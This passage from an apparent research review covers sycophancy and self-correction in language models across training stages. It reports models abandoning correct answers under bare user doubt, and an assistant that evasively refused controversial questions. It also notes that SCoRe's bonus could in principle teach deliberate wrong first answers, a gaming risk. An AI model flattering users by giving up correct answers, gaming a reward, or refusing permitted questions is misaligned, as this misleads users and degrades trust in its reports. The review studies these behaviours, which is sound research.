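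Krishna and colleagues suspect that RLHF is partly to blame, but they tested only one model. Their suspicion reflects a common explanation of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. If people prefer answers that agree with them, preference training will reward agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of Anthropic's preference data, which found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of people's choices. It also cites Perez and colleagues (2022), who found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.

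Yao and colleagues tested the explanation on 13 checkpoints from five model families, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered a multiple-choice question with a single letter. The user then replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or suggesting another answer. The researchers counted how often the model abandoned a correct answer.

They also measured how firmly the model had held that answer, because the rate at which a model changes its answers can be misleading. Suppose a model gives 60% to its own answer and 30% to an alternative. Its lead, measured as the logarithm of the ratio, is ln(60/30), or about 0.7. If it gives them 98% and 1%, the lead is about 4.6. A hint that reduces the lead by 1 changes the model's answer in the first case but not in the second, though its effect on the lead is the same. On average, post-training made the leads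 2 to 20 times larger. This should make a model less likely to correct a wrong answer, as well as less likely to abandon a right one after a bad hint.

Larger leads protected the post-trained models when a user's suggestion came before the question, but protected them much less in conversation. The three measurable base models usually dropped no more than 20% of their right answers, and almost none of their firmest ones. The released models dropped over half of their loosely held right answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones. At equal firmness, every post-trained model dropped right answers more often than its base model.

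Preference training was not the only cause of models giving in. In the Tülu 3 line, the SFT model gave in most often, and DPO reduced the problem. In the Olmo 2 line, giving in became more common after SFT, increased again after DPO, and was most common in the released model.

Yao and colleagues did not count how often the objection led models to correct mistakes, so their results cannot show which models gained or lost accuracy overall. The lower harm rate of base models seems to favour a positive D, but a base model may keep its answers, right or wrong, simply because next-token training favours text that is consistent with what came before.

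### Why studies of base models disagree

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite pattern. It tested Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 on arithmetic and medical questions, then challenged their answers with four increasingly forceful rebuttals, ranging from a simple objection to one with arguments and citations. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested Olmo 3 after SFT and after later training stages. It used 11 challenges of varying force on 1,000 MMLU questions that every model had answered correctly. The table shows how often models changed right answers to wrong ones.

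| Study and model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Yang, Zehr and colleagues, Olmo 3 7B | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Yang, Zehr and colleagues, Tülu 3 8B | 59% | 51% | 45% | 46% |
| Yang, Zehr and colleagues, SmolLM3 3B | 66% | 53% | 48% | 43% |
| Blank and colleagues, Olmo 3 7B | not tested | 12% | 32% | about the same |

Yao and colleagues also tested the base model of Tülu 3, Llama-3.1-8B. It gave in to 59% of the rebuttals in one study and usually to no more than 20% of the objections in the other, so the difference must come from the method. A false argument or citation gives a model something to continue from, unlike a bare objection. Yang, Zehr and colleagues also let the models write freely and had another model judge the results. They discarded incoherent answers, which were especially common from base models, so the remaining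 answers may not be typical.

Another problem is that models often change their answers for no apparent reason, according to *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026). The study tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models, mostly on short moral scenarios. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict so that every checkpoint had the same one to defend. The user then disagreed, asked a question such as "Are you sure?", or made a neutral remark about having looked at the question again that evening. At the end of Olmo 3's main pretraining, the model had a 46% probability of changing its verdict after the neutral remark alone.

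After subtracting such changes, Huang and Cai found that most model lines already gave in to pressure before post-training. In Olmo 3, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of mid-training, when the developers introduced data containing instructions. The effect of bare challenges rose slightly later. In Apertus, another open model, the effect of an opposing opinion stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 10 to 27 points. From base to final model, the typical change was 11 points, up in some lines and down in others.

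Differences in the base models' training may explain part of the disagreement. The base models that Yao and colleagues could measure came from the Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, while Olmo 3's base model was trained on instructions and reasoning traces during mid-training. A recent base model can apparently learn to give in, and to write "wait", before any preference training. But these tests used planted moral verdicts, so their results may not apply to a model's own solutions to reasoning problems. A changed verdict might also correct a mistake, so the rates of change don't measure harm.

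*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside a model when it drops a right answer. A small set of attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text, influenced these switches and responded disproportionately to expressions of user doubt. This supports the idea that a reflection prompt can act through the doubt it expresses, apart from any checking it leads to. Yao and colleagues report that the same study found base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave up their answers about half the time under a bare challenge, so this sensitivity may not require preference training.

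### What preference training adds

The studies agree better on what happens between SFT and the end of preference training. Three groups (Yao and colleagues; Yang, Zehr and colleagues; and Blank and colleagues) found that DPO made Tülu 3 models less likely to give in. All three found that models in the Olmo lines became more likely to give in, by 3 to 20 points.

Blank and colleagues traced Olmo 3's increase to the source of its preference data. Half of the pairs simply treated an answer from Qwen3-32B as better than one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger Qwen model is also 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give in to a user. After DPO on these pairs, the model dropped 35% of its right answers under pressure. Swapping the labels, so that the smaller model's answers counted as better, reduced the rate to 0.6%.

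The pairs contained no obvious examples of a model giving in. Only 4% had more than one turn, and an automatic search found just 11 in which a user corrected a fact. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the new model's tendency to give in had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the difference between the teachers. SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase. DPO seems to have passed on a general difference between the two teachers, including a trait that no single example showed.

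This is the clearest evidence that preference training can change the harm rate, and it shows that the rate can go up or down. It is weak evidence about the preferences of human annotators, because a rule about model size determined which answers counted as better. The 0.6% model may not revise well, since it might also leave wrong answers unchanged.

Suppose a model has 60% of its answers right before it sees a prompt that hints at a mistake. At Olmo 3's harm rate after SFT, 12%, it would lose 7.2 points of accuracy, and at the rate after DPO, 32%, it would lose 19.2. To break even, it would have to correct 18% of its wrong answers in the first case and 48% in the second. If the recovery rate did not change, DPO would reduce the gain from the prompt by 12 points and increase the part of D that comes from preference training by the same amount.

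This effect should shrink with neutral wording, whereas a real habit of checking would leave little for any reflection prompt to add.

### The missing direct test

No experiment found so far gives the same neutral reflection prompt to the base, SFT, preference-trained and RLVR versions of one model and reports how many wrong answers each version corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. Yao and colleagues come closest, but in their experiment the user disagrees with the model, the models answer with a single letter, and they track only answers that were initially correct.

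Tülu 3 would suit such a test because its developers have released the SFT, DPO and final models, and because its Llama-3.1 base kept answering in the required format. Yao and colleagues had to leave the Olmo 2 base out of the conversation test because it stopped answering with a letter on the second turn.

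## Why assistants leave their own errors uncorrected

Tsui (2025) argues in *Self-Correction Bench* that assistants can correct their mistakes but have learned from polished examples to carry on as if they had made none. This is almost the opposite of what the hypothesis assumes, which is that feedback-trained assistants already check their work unprompted. If Tsui is right, a cue such as "Wait" would be especially useful for assistants, because it would get them to use an ability they rarely use unprompted. If base models still had the habit of correcting themselves, they would gain less from the cue, and D would be negative.

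### The same error in two places

Tsui (revised 2026) put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In the simplest example, the user asked what 1 + 1 equals, and the error was "The answer is 3." The model objected and answered 2 when the error was in the user's message, but when its own reply already began with the error, it ended the reply there.

The benchmark has three sets of questions. SCLI5 contains 286 trivial ones, such as which letter comes after A. GSM8K-SC contains 1,313 school arithmetic problems, each with a solution into which GPT-4.1 had introduced a mistake. PRM800K-SC contains 448 competition problems with wrong solutions that a version of GPT-4 had produced by itself. Tsui tested 14 non-reasoning models and counted an error as corrected if the model reached the right answer. The measure is

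blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A blind spot of 0% means the error's location made no difference, and 100% means the model never recovered from the error in its own reply. On GSM8K-SC, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message but only 1.9% of the time when the error was in its own reply. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97.1%. The average over all 14 models and three datasets was 64.5%.

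| Average accuracy | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Because the measure is a ratio, it can be large even when the difference in accuracy is small. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a blind spot of 89% on PRM800K-SC, where its two scores were 18.1% and 2.0%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a smaller blind spot on SCLI5, 57%, but a much wider gap between its scores, which were 99.7% and 42.7%.

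The two conditions also differ in whether the model has to write a new reply. When the error is in a user's message, it does, and it can ignore the wrong solution and solve the problem from scratch. When the error is in the model's own reply, that reply already contains an answer and may look finished. Several models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, often added nothing to it. Tsui counts these empty continuations as failures to correct. They do leave the user with a wrong answer, but they may reflect a tendency to stop after an answer more than an inability to detect the mistake.

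### What "Wait" recovers

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, from 64.5% to about 7%. The models' average accuracy across the three sets rose from 29% to 75%, so the 89.3% is not the share of errors they corrected.

"But" and "However" also raised accuracy on GSM8K-SC, to 61.1% and 60.2%, compared with 79.6% for "Wait". All three words signal a change of course and stop the model from ending its reply at once, so comparing them cannot separate these two effects.

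Tsui then compared the cue with training for reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on errors in the model's own reply, from the July 2025 version of the study.

| Non-reasoning model | No cue | With "Wait" | Reasoning counterpart, no cue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3 (counterpart: R1) | 57.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 (Phi-4-reasoning-plus) | 32.5% | 70.4% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B (thinking mode) | 12.1% | 88.4% | 84.3% |
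| Qwen3-30B-A3B (thinking mode) | 10.2% | 86.9% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-32B (thinking mode) | 4.6% | 79.1% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (thinking mode) | 33.5% | 86.5% | 87.6% |

In the revised version, the DeepSeek figures are 56.7%, 90.2% and 90.8%, so the model with the cue scores slightly below R1 instead of slightly above it. In both versions, the one-word cue brings most of these models close to their reasoning counterparts.

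But the benchmark is an easier test of the cue than practical use would be. As in Essential AI's experiment, "Wait" appears only after a mistake, so reconsidering is always correct. The reasoning models had to decide for themselves whether to reconsider.

The Qwen3 results also complicate the idea that models lack the habit of correcting their own errors because of how developers trained them. Each Qwen3 model is a single network trained to reason at length, but the prompt format determines whether it does so before answering. In non-thinking mode, Qwen3-14B corrected only 0.4% of the trivial errors in SCLI5. A model that has learned to reflect may do so only in the format used to train that behavior.

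### Training data without corrections

Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to the examples that models learn from. People who write demonstrations usually submit the finished answer without the false starts, so the examples include many correct solutions but few cases in which a writer makes a mistake, notices it and corrects it.

To test this, Tsui counted sentences that began with words such as "Wait", "But", "However", "Hold on" or "Hmm" in datasets for training assistants. In five ordinary instruction and feedback datasets, which ranged from 9,846 human-written conversations to 7.4 million examples, about 5% to 10% of responses contained at least one such sentence. In two large datasets of reasoning models' output, the median response contained 30 in one dataset and 170 in the other.

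These counts probably exaggerate the contrast. Reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers, so any given word has more chances to appear, and "But" and "However" have many uses besides correction. A third reasoning dataset, s1K-1.1, had a median of zero. Still, length alone can't easily explain a difference between 0 and 170, and the difference fits Kou and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on reasoning traces usually introduces the word "wait".

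Tsui proposes that preference training could have a similar effect if raters favour a polished answer over one that contains a mistake and its correction. Tsui also suggests that AI-generated training data carries the same preference, because the models that produce or score it learned from human feedback. This is plausible, but the word counts do not test it. A test would compare preferred answers with rejected ones, ideally in pairs where both answers reach the same result but only one includes a visible correction.

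More direct evidence comes from adding corrections to the training data. When Tsui fine-tuned on 5,306 traces with corrections, the blind spot fell by 76.0%. Comparing two models on two BIG-Bench Mistake tasks gives similar evidence. When tracking shuffled objects, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct reached the right answer 93.1% of the time if the error was in the user's message, but 12.7% if it was in its own reply. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning that model on R1's written reasoning, scored 97.3% on errors in the user's message and 95.0% on its own. On logical deduction, the same fine-tuning reduced the blind spot from 47% to 23%.

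Both results show that SFT on corrections can give an assistant a habit it lacked, even after preference training. They do not show that preference training removed the habit, because correction data might help just as much if the model had never had it.

### Whose words the model is judging

Assistants may also leave their own errors uncorrected because they learn to treat text differently depending on who appears to have written it. Tsui steered two models along the direction in their activations that corresponds to conversational role. On GSM8K-SC, this raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on errors in its own reply from 1.9% to 31.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 19.0% to 60.8%. Steering just as strongly in a random direction produced 2.8% and 19.2%, so disturbing the activations in general does not explain the gains.

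Steering closed about half of the gap between the two locations, so the model's representation of whose turn it is accounts for part of the blind spot. The steering direction, which Tsui computed from GSM8K-SC, helped less on PRM800K-SC, where it raised Llama's accuracy from 2.0% to at most 13.4%.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, reached a similar conclusion by changing only the label on an error. They added a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, to a model's otherwise sound reasoning and asked it to check that reasoning. In other conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a calculator's output, or an entry in the system's memory. They counted how often the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

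Llama-3.3-70B never corrected a wrong claim that appeared only in its own reasoning, but did so in 86.7% of cases when the claim also appeared as a memory entry. For Qwen2.5-72B, the correction rate rose from 16.7% to 70.0%. Repeating the claim inside Qwen's own reasoning raised the rate only to 23.3%, so repetition alone does not explain the increase. At least one label attributing the claim to a source outside the model's reasoning significantly raised the correction rate in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, although each combination had only 30 problems.

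The outside labels, however, made no statistically significant difference to how often the models' final answers were right. When the false claim stayed in their own reasoning, the two models still reached the right answer in 70% and 77% of cases, usually by redoing the calculation without mentioning the claim. With the labels, these scores changed by between −13 and +17 percentage points. The largest rise in explicit corrections was Llama's with the memory label, where its score fell by 13 points.

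A count of explicit corrections could understate how often assistants reflect without being prompted, because it would miss these silent repairs, which Essential AI would class as implicit reflection.

Warning a model that it may have made errors did not produce more explicit corrections. When Chen, Su and colleagues replaced the audit request with a warning that previous thoughts might contain errors, Qwen's rate of explicit correction fell from 16.7% to 3.3%. A warning about its arithmetic reduced the rate to zero. Self-Refine's critique step also lowered the rate in both models. A reflection prompt can thus lead a model to recalculate without identifying what went wrong.

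Chen, Su and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning teaches models to respond to outside messages but gives them little practice in rejecting their own reasoning, but they did not compare models before and after tuning. They also conclude that the role label matters more than the word "Wait". However, they did not test Tsui's cue, because they put "Wait" in the user's message rather than in the model's own reply.

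### A mathematical account

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) try to derive the blind spot from how errors spread inside a model. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state and multiply the matrices that describe how each step passes the disturbance on. The product's spectral radius, ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Under repeated multiplication, a disturbance dies out if ρ is below 1 and can persist or grow if ρ is at least 1. According to their theory, the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, SFT on error-free answers produces this condition, and reinforcement learning on outcomes removes it.

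According to the theory, a cue of strength κ triggers correction if

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

This formula gives no useful threshold for the models that need a cue. Petrova and Vejsiu estimate ρ at 1.31 for Llama-3-8B, which makes the threshold about −0.13. Since κ cannot be negative, any word should work. They acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous when ρ is 1 or more. To explain the success of "Wait", they use ρ = 0.95, a value at which their theory predicts no blind spot.

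The theory also treats an outside error as fixed text and the model's own error as a disturbance in its internal state, but in Tsui's benchmark both errors are text that the researcher inserted. The experiments do not separate SFT from reinforcement learning either, because one of the two models labelled as trained by reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, learned from R1's written reasoning through SFT. The reported average blind spot of 64.5% does not match the paper's figures for its four language models, which average about 36%. The theory therefore adds little support to the claim that ordinary post-training suppresses correction.

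### Planted errors and a model's own

Tsui's benchmark plants mistakes in solutions, mostly for questions that the model could have answered correctly. To correct such a mistake, the model only has to do what it could have done at the start. A model's own errors, however, occur mostly on questions it finds difficult or misunderstands.

Tsui checked this by showing three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters their own errors. Even with the error in the user's message, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and question set. Excluding the two hardest sources of mathematics problems raised the rates on one set to between 10.5% and 12.5%. The comparable average for planted errors on GSM8K-SC was 88.1%. The models therefore seem to lack the ability to correct most of their real errors, and moving the error to the user's message does not give them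 that ability.

The difference greatly affects the expected gain from a cue. Suppose an assistant answers 80% of questions correctly. If "Wait" led it to correct 80% of its errors, roughly the rate for planted errors on GSM8K-SC, accuracy would rise by up to 16 points. If it corrected only 8% of them, accuracy would rise by at most 1.6 points, and changing 2% of its correct answers to wrong ones would cancel that gain.

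The two kinds of test gave opposite results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On planted errors in PRM800K-SC, the cue "Wait" raised the model's accuracy from 2.0% to 19.4%. Zhu and colleagues found that the cue lowered accuracy by about 4 points on the model's own answers to MATH-500, which comes from the same collection of competition problems. Their test included correct answers, which the model could change to wrong ones.

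Training on planted errors has a similar limitation. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small instruction-tuned models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. A fifth of the training solutions contained planted mistakes, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The researchers then gave the models unfinished solutions that ended in an error. Some errors came from the program that had produced the training mistakes, and others from a version of the same model fine-tuned only on correct solutions.

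On Sudoku, the Qwen2.5 model recognised 94% of the artificial errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, it recognised 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of the artificial ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the same wrong step a quarter of the time.

The artificial errors resembled natural ones. For multiplication, 10,000 draws from the program exactly reproduced at least 95% of a sample of natural errors. The difference seems to be where the errors occur. A program can insert a wrong digit into a sum that the model would have got right, but a natural error occurs where the model's own calculation goes wrong, and repeating that calculation may give the same result. Wu and colleagues used models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better. Still, their results give reason to doubt that Tsui's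 76.0% reduction would carry over to a model's own mistakes.

### Suppression or absence

Post-training suppresses reflection only if models reflected more before it. Tsui has no evidence that they did, because the study included no model with pretraining only. Tsui uses "base model" for the non-reasoning model in each pair, such as DeepSeek-V3 or Phi-4, but these models are all instruction-tuned.

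Assistants may leave their own errors uncorrected because models seldom learn self-correction from pretraining text and ordinary post-training does not add the habit. The small Qwen2.5 base model that Zhu and colleagues tested hardly ever reflected unprompted. The cue "Wait" also helped Essential AI's pretrained checkpoints, so its effect does not depend on post-training having suppressed the habit.

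If neither base models nor models trained on human feedback had the habit of correcting themselves, a cue could help both, and D could be close to zero instead of negative. Either way, the benchmark results are evidence against the assumption that ordinary assistants reliably correct themselves unprompted, at least when the errors are planted.

The benchmark would need some changes to work on base models, because its blind-spot formula compares a user's message with an assistant's reply, and a base model has not learned to treat these as the words of different speakers. A researcher could instead measure how often a base model recovers from an error in the text it is continuing, with and without "Wait", and repeat the test after SFT and after preference training. If recovery without "Wait" dropped between two stages, that would be evidence that the later stage suppressed self-correction.

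## How training builds reflection into a model

Ordinary assistants may not reliably check their own work, but some kinds of training could teach them to. A model could internalise reflection in two ways. It might learn to check its answer unprompted. On the ticket problem, it would write "4 × 9 = 36. Wait, the fee applies once per order, so the total is $30." Or it might learn to give the answer that checking would have produced, and write only "$30". Only the first is a habit of reflection, but both would leave less for a reflection prompt to add.

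### Preference training on whole answers

Because ordinary preference training compares finished answers, it encourages visible checking only if raters like to read it. Raters can also create unintended habits. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report in *Constitutional AI* that Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and that the resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable message, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. Tsui suspects a preference for polished answers, which could discourage reflection in the same way, although Bai and colleagues did not test this.

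### Fine-tuning on revised answers

Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method for making an assistant less harmful with little human labelling. It uses self-reflection prompts only to produce training data. An assistant trained with RLHF to be helpful first answers a prompt that someone wrote to provoke a harmful reply. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. When prompted to critique its reply, the assistant notes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. When prompted to revise the reply, it advises against hacking. The assistant revises each reply four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.

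Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the original prompts and the revised replies, mixed with ordinary helpful replies. They left out the critiques, so the training data contained no examples of a writer noticing a problem and fixing it. The new model learned to write something like the revision on its first attempt, which is internalisation in the second sense. It was less harmful than the helpful assistant.

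The critiques may not have mattered much even for producing the data. When the researchers skipped them and asked directly for revisions, large models' revisions scored almost as well. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the first replies.

In the method's second stage, a model compares pairs of replies and picks the less harmful one. A reward model learns from about 183,000 of these comparisons and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then follows, as in RLHF. The results concern harm rather than reasoning. An assistant can often make a harmful reply safer by declining the request, but it has no similarly general way to fix an arithmetic error.

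### Two ways that copying corrections fails

SFT could also use examples that include both the mistake and its correction. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues tested this on Google's assistant Gemini 1.5 Flash in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The model solved competition problems and then received an instruction that began "There might be an error in the solution above".

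The researchers built the training examples in two ways. One method, STaR, kept only the cases where the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The other, Pair-SFT, matched wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. They also tried adding pairs in which both answers were right. The table compares these methods with SCoRe, the researchers' own method. The recovery and harm rates in the table are calculated from the published results.

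| Training | First answer | Second answer | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR, with right-to-right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Kumar and colleagues identified two reasons why SFT did so little. The first is that the errors in the training data differ from the errors the model makes later. During Pair-SFT, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model but worse at correcting its own. The same thing happened with code. After Pair-SFT, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%, but revising its own programs lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points.

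The second is collapse, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then repeat it. Both SFT methods produced models that often made no edits at all. In the most extreme case, Pair-SFT with right-to-right pairs, revision corrected no wrong answers and made no right answers wrong.

Reinforcement learning does not automatically prevent collapse. When the researchers rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved, but the difference between them did not grow. On the training problems, solving a problem on the first try and repeating the answer earns the same reward as making a mistake and fixing it.

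### Rewarding an improved second answer

SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) is designed to make correction the more rewarding strategy. The model practises on its own current answers, which avoids a mismatch between the mistakes it trains on and the mistakes it makes. A program scores each answer as right (1) or wrong (0).

In the first stage, training maximises

r₂ − β × KL₁,

where r₂ is the score of the second answer, KL₁ measures how far the model's first answers have moved from those of the original model, and β is a large enough constant to keep them close. Since the first answer can hardly change, the model can earn more only by improving the second.

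The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement:

r₁ + r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁).

A smaller penalty still limits how far the model can drift. If α is 2, for example, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3, two right answers earn 2, two wrong ones earn 0, and a right answer followed by a wrong one earns −1. Repeating a wrong answer is therefore no longer the best strategy.

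A bonus this large could in principle teach a model to get its first answer wrong deliberately. First-answer accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, so this does not seem to have happened.

On the 500 test problems, the original model corrected 23 wrong answers and spoiled 79 right ones when it revised. After SCoRe, it corrected 29 and spoiled 7. Revision had lowered accuracy by 11.2 percentage points before SCoRe and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers.

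On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, SCoRe also made Gemini 1.0 Pro better at fixing mistakes. Its recovery rate rose from about 17% to 32%, and its gain from revision rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so these figures are less certain.

SCoRe's first stage and its bonus both contributed to the gain from revision on the competition problems, which fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus. Training can also improve a model's first answers without teaching it to revise them. Reinforcement learning on single answers produced the best first answers, at 61.8%, but revision then lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

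Extra computation also improved SCoRe's accuracy more when some of it was used for revisions than with voting alone. With 32 solutions per problem, majority voting raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Splitting the 32 evenly between first answers and revisions raised it by 10.5.

The model still revises in response to an instruction, so these results do not show spontaneous reflection. SCoRe made a reflection prompt more useful rather than redundant.

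### What models learn from reasoning traces

Kou et al. and Tsui found that fine-tuning on another model's reasoning can teach a model to write "wait" and to correct planted errors. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng et al. (2025) examined how often such reflection changes a model's own answers.

Researchers collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. Another language model marked every line that stated a possible final answer, and human reviewers judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. The researchers treated the text between one possible answer and the next as a reflection.

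More than 90% of reflections kept the previous answer, and generally fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of a model's tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Reflection should confirm an answer that is right, and even a small gain in accuracy can remove a good share of the errors. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Its error rate rose from 15.3% to 19.1%, which suggests that later reflection had been removing about a fifth of the errors in its first answers. Some of the drop might have occurred because the program that detected answers stopped the model too early.

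The definition of reflection also excludes any checking a model does before its first complete answer. If a model corrects a multiplication error partway through and then reaches the right total, its first answer counts as correct. Better first answers may therefore come partly from models checking their intermediate steps without being prompted.

The researchers then tested what models learn from reflection in training data. They cut reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B at each answer from the first to the sixth, and had the original model finish each reply. This gave six datasets of 28 million tokens each, all with correct solutions but different amounts of reflection. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these datasets.

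Among models trained on Qwen3-8B's traces, those trained on the most reflection scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain and later reflection for only 0.3, although the models wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection per solution. Kang and colleagues suggest that longer traces help by showing several ways to solve the same problem.

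Most of the reflections in this experiment probably repeated a right answer, because the researchers had chosen traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They therefore ran another experiment, varying the share of traces that contained a real correction from 0% to 100%. The share made almost no difference to how often the models corrected a wrong answer. Llama's next answer was right 5.0% to 5.9% of the time and Qwen's 3.6% to 4.6%, with no upward trend as corrections became more common.

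### Rewarding correct final answers

RLVR rewards only the final answer, so it could strengthen either kind of internalisation. Kang and colleagues compared two reasoning models before and after RLVR. The 7-billion-parameter model's first answers improved by 7.7 points, while the contribution of later reflection grew by 0.1. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3.

Both models had already learned from reasoning traces, so this comparison shows what RLVR adds to existing reflection, but not whether it can create reflection in a model that lacks it. Kou and colleagues' evidence suggests that RLVR seldom makes a model start using the word "wait" if the base model didn't already use it, even when accuracy rises sharply.

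In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about reinforcement learning. They cite the split of 3.75 and 0.3 points as evidence that SFT teaches a model to write reflective text but not when to revise. They argue that reinforcement learning does teach a model when to revise.

Researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers, then tested them on three-digit numbers multiplied by numbers of three to nine digits. On the easier problems, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on solutions with reflection gave similar results. When the second number had six digits, however, the SFT model scored 49% and the reinforcement learning model 90%. When it had nine digits, the scores were 0% and 34%. Each test had 100 problems.

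To explain the difference, Zhao and colleagues treat reflection as a series of attempts. Let s be the chance that an attempt is right, k the chance that the model keeps a right answer, and w the chance that it rejects a wrong one and tries again. If these chances stay constant, then

accuracy = s × k / (1 − s × (1 − k) − (1 − s) × w).

The numerator is the chance that an attempt is right and the model keeps it. The denominator is the chance that the model stops after an attempt. Suppose s is 20% and the model keeps every right answer. Accuracy is 20% if the model rejects no wrong answers and about 33% if it rejects half of them.

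In the reinforcement learning model, w stayed at roughly 40% to 60% even on the harder problems, but in the SFT model it fell almost to zero. The researchers attribute the drop to SFT rewarding a model for copying every token, which lets hundreds of tokens of working outweigh the few that decide whether to try again. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for its final answer and applies that same reward to both the working and the decision.

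The SFT model's individual attempts also got worse more quickly, so better decisions cannot be the whole explanation. By the nine-digit problems, its attempts were almost never right, so trying again would not have helped.

The two studies may have found different results because they used different tasks. Models often got the harder multiplications wrong on the first attempt, and repeating the calculation could fix some of these errors. The reasoning models in Kang and colleagues' study faced varied competition problems, and their remaining errors may have been harder to correct. The models in that study trained by reinforcement learning also mostly confirmed their first answers, which counts against a general rule that this training produces effective revision.

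Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, found that reinforcement learning may need an existing ability to build on. They used reinforcement learning to reward Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for correct answers, then gave the models their own wrong solutions to Korean mathematics problems. The models corrected only 4% to 10% of them. When the researchers first fine-tuned a small set of neurons important for processing Korean, using solutions that contained corrections and moved from English to Korean, the correction rates after reinforcement learning rose to between 53% and 71%. The fine-tuning taught both language and correction, so the experiment does not show which of them caused the improvement.

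Another form of reinforcement learning rewards the reflection itself. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025), a model that fails a task is told so, writes a reflection on what went wrong, and tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, training rewards only the tokens of the reflection.

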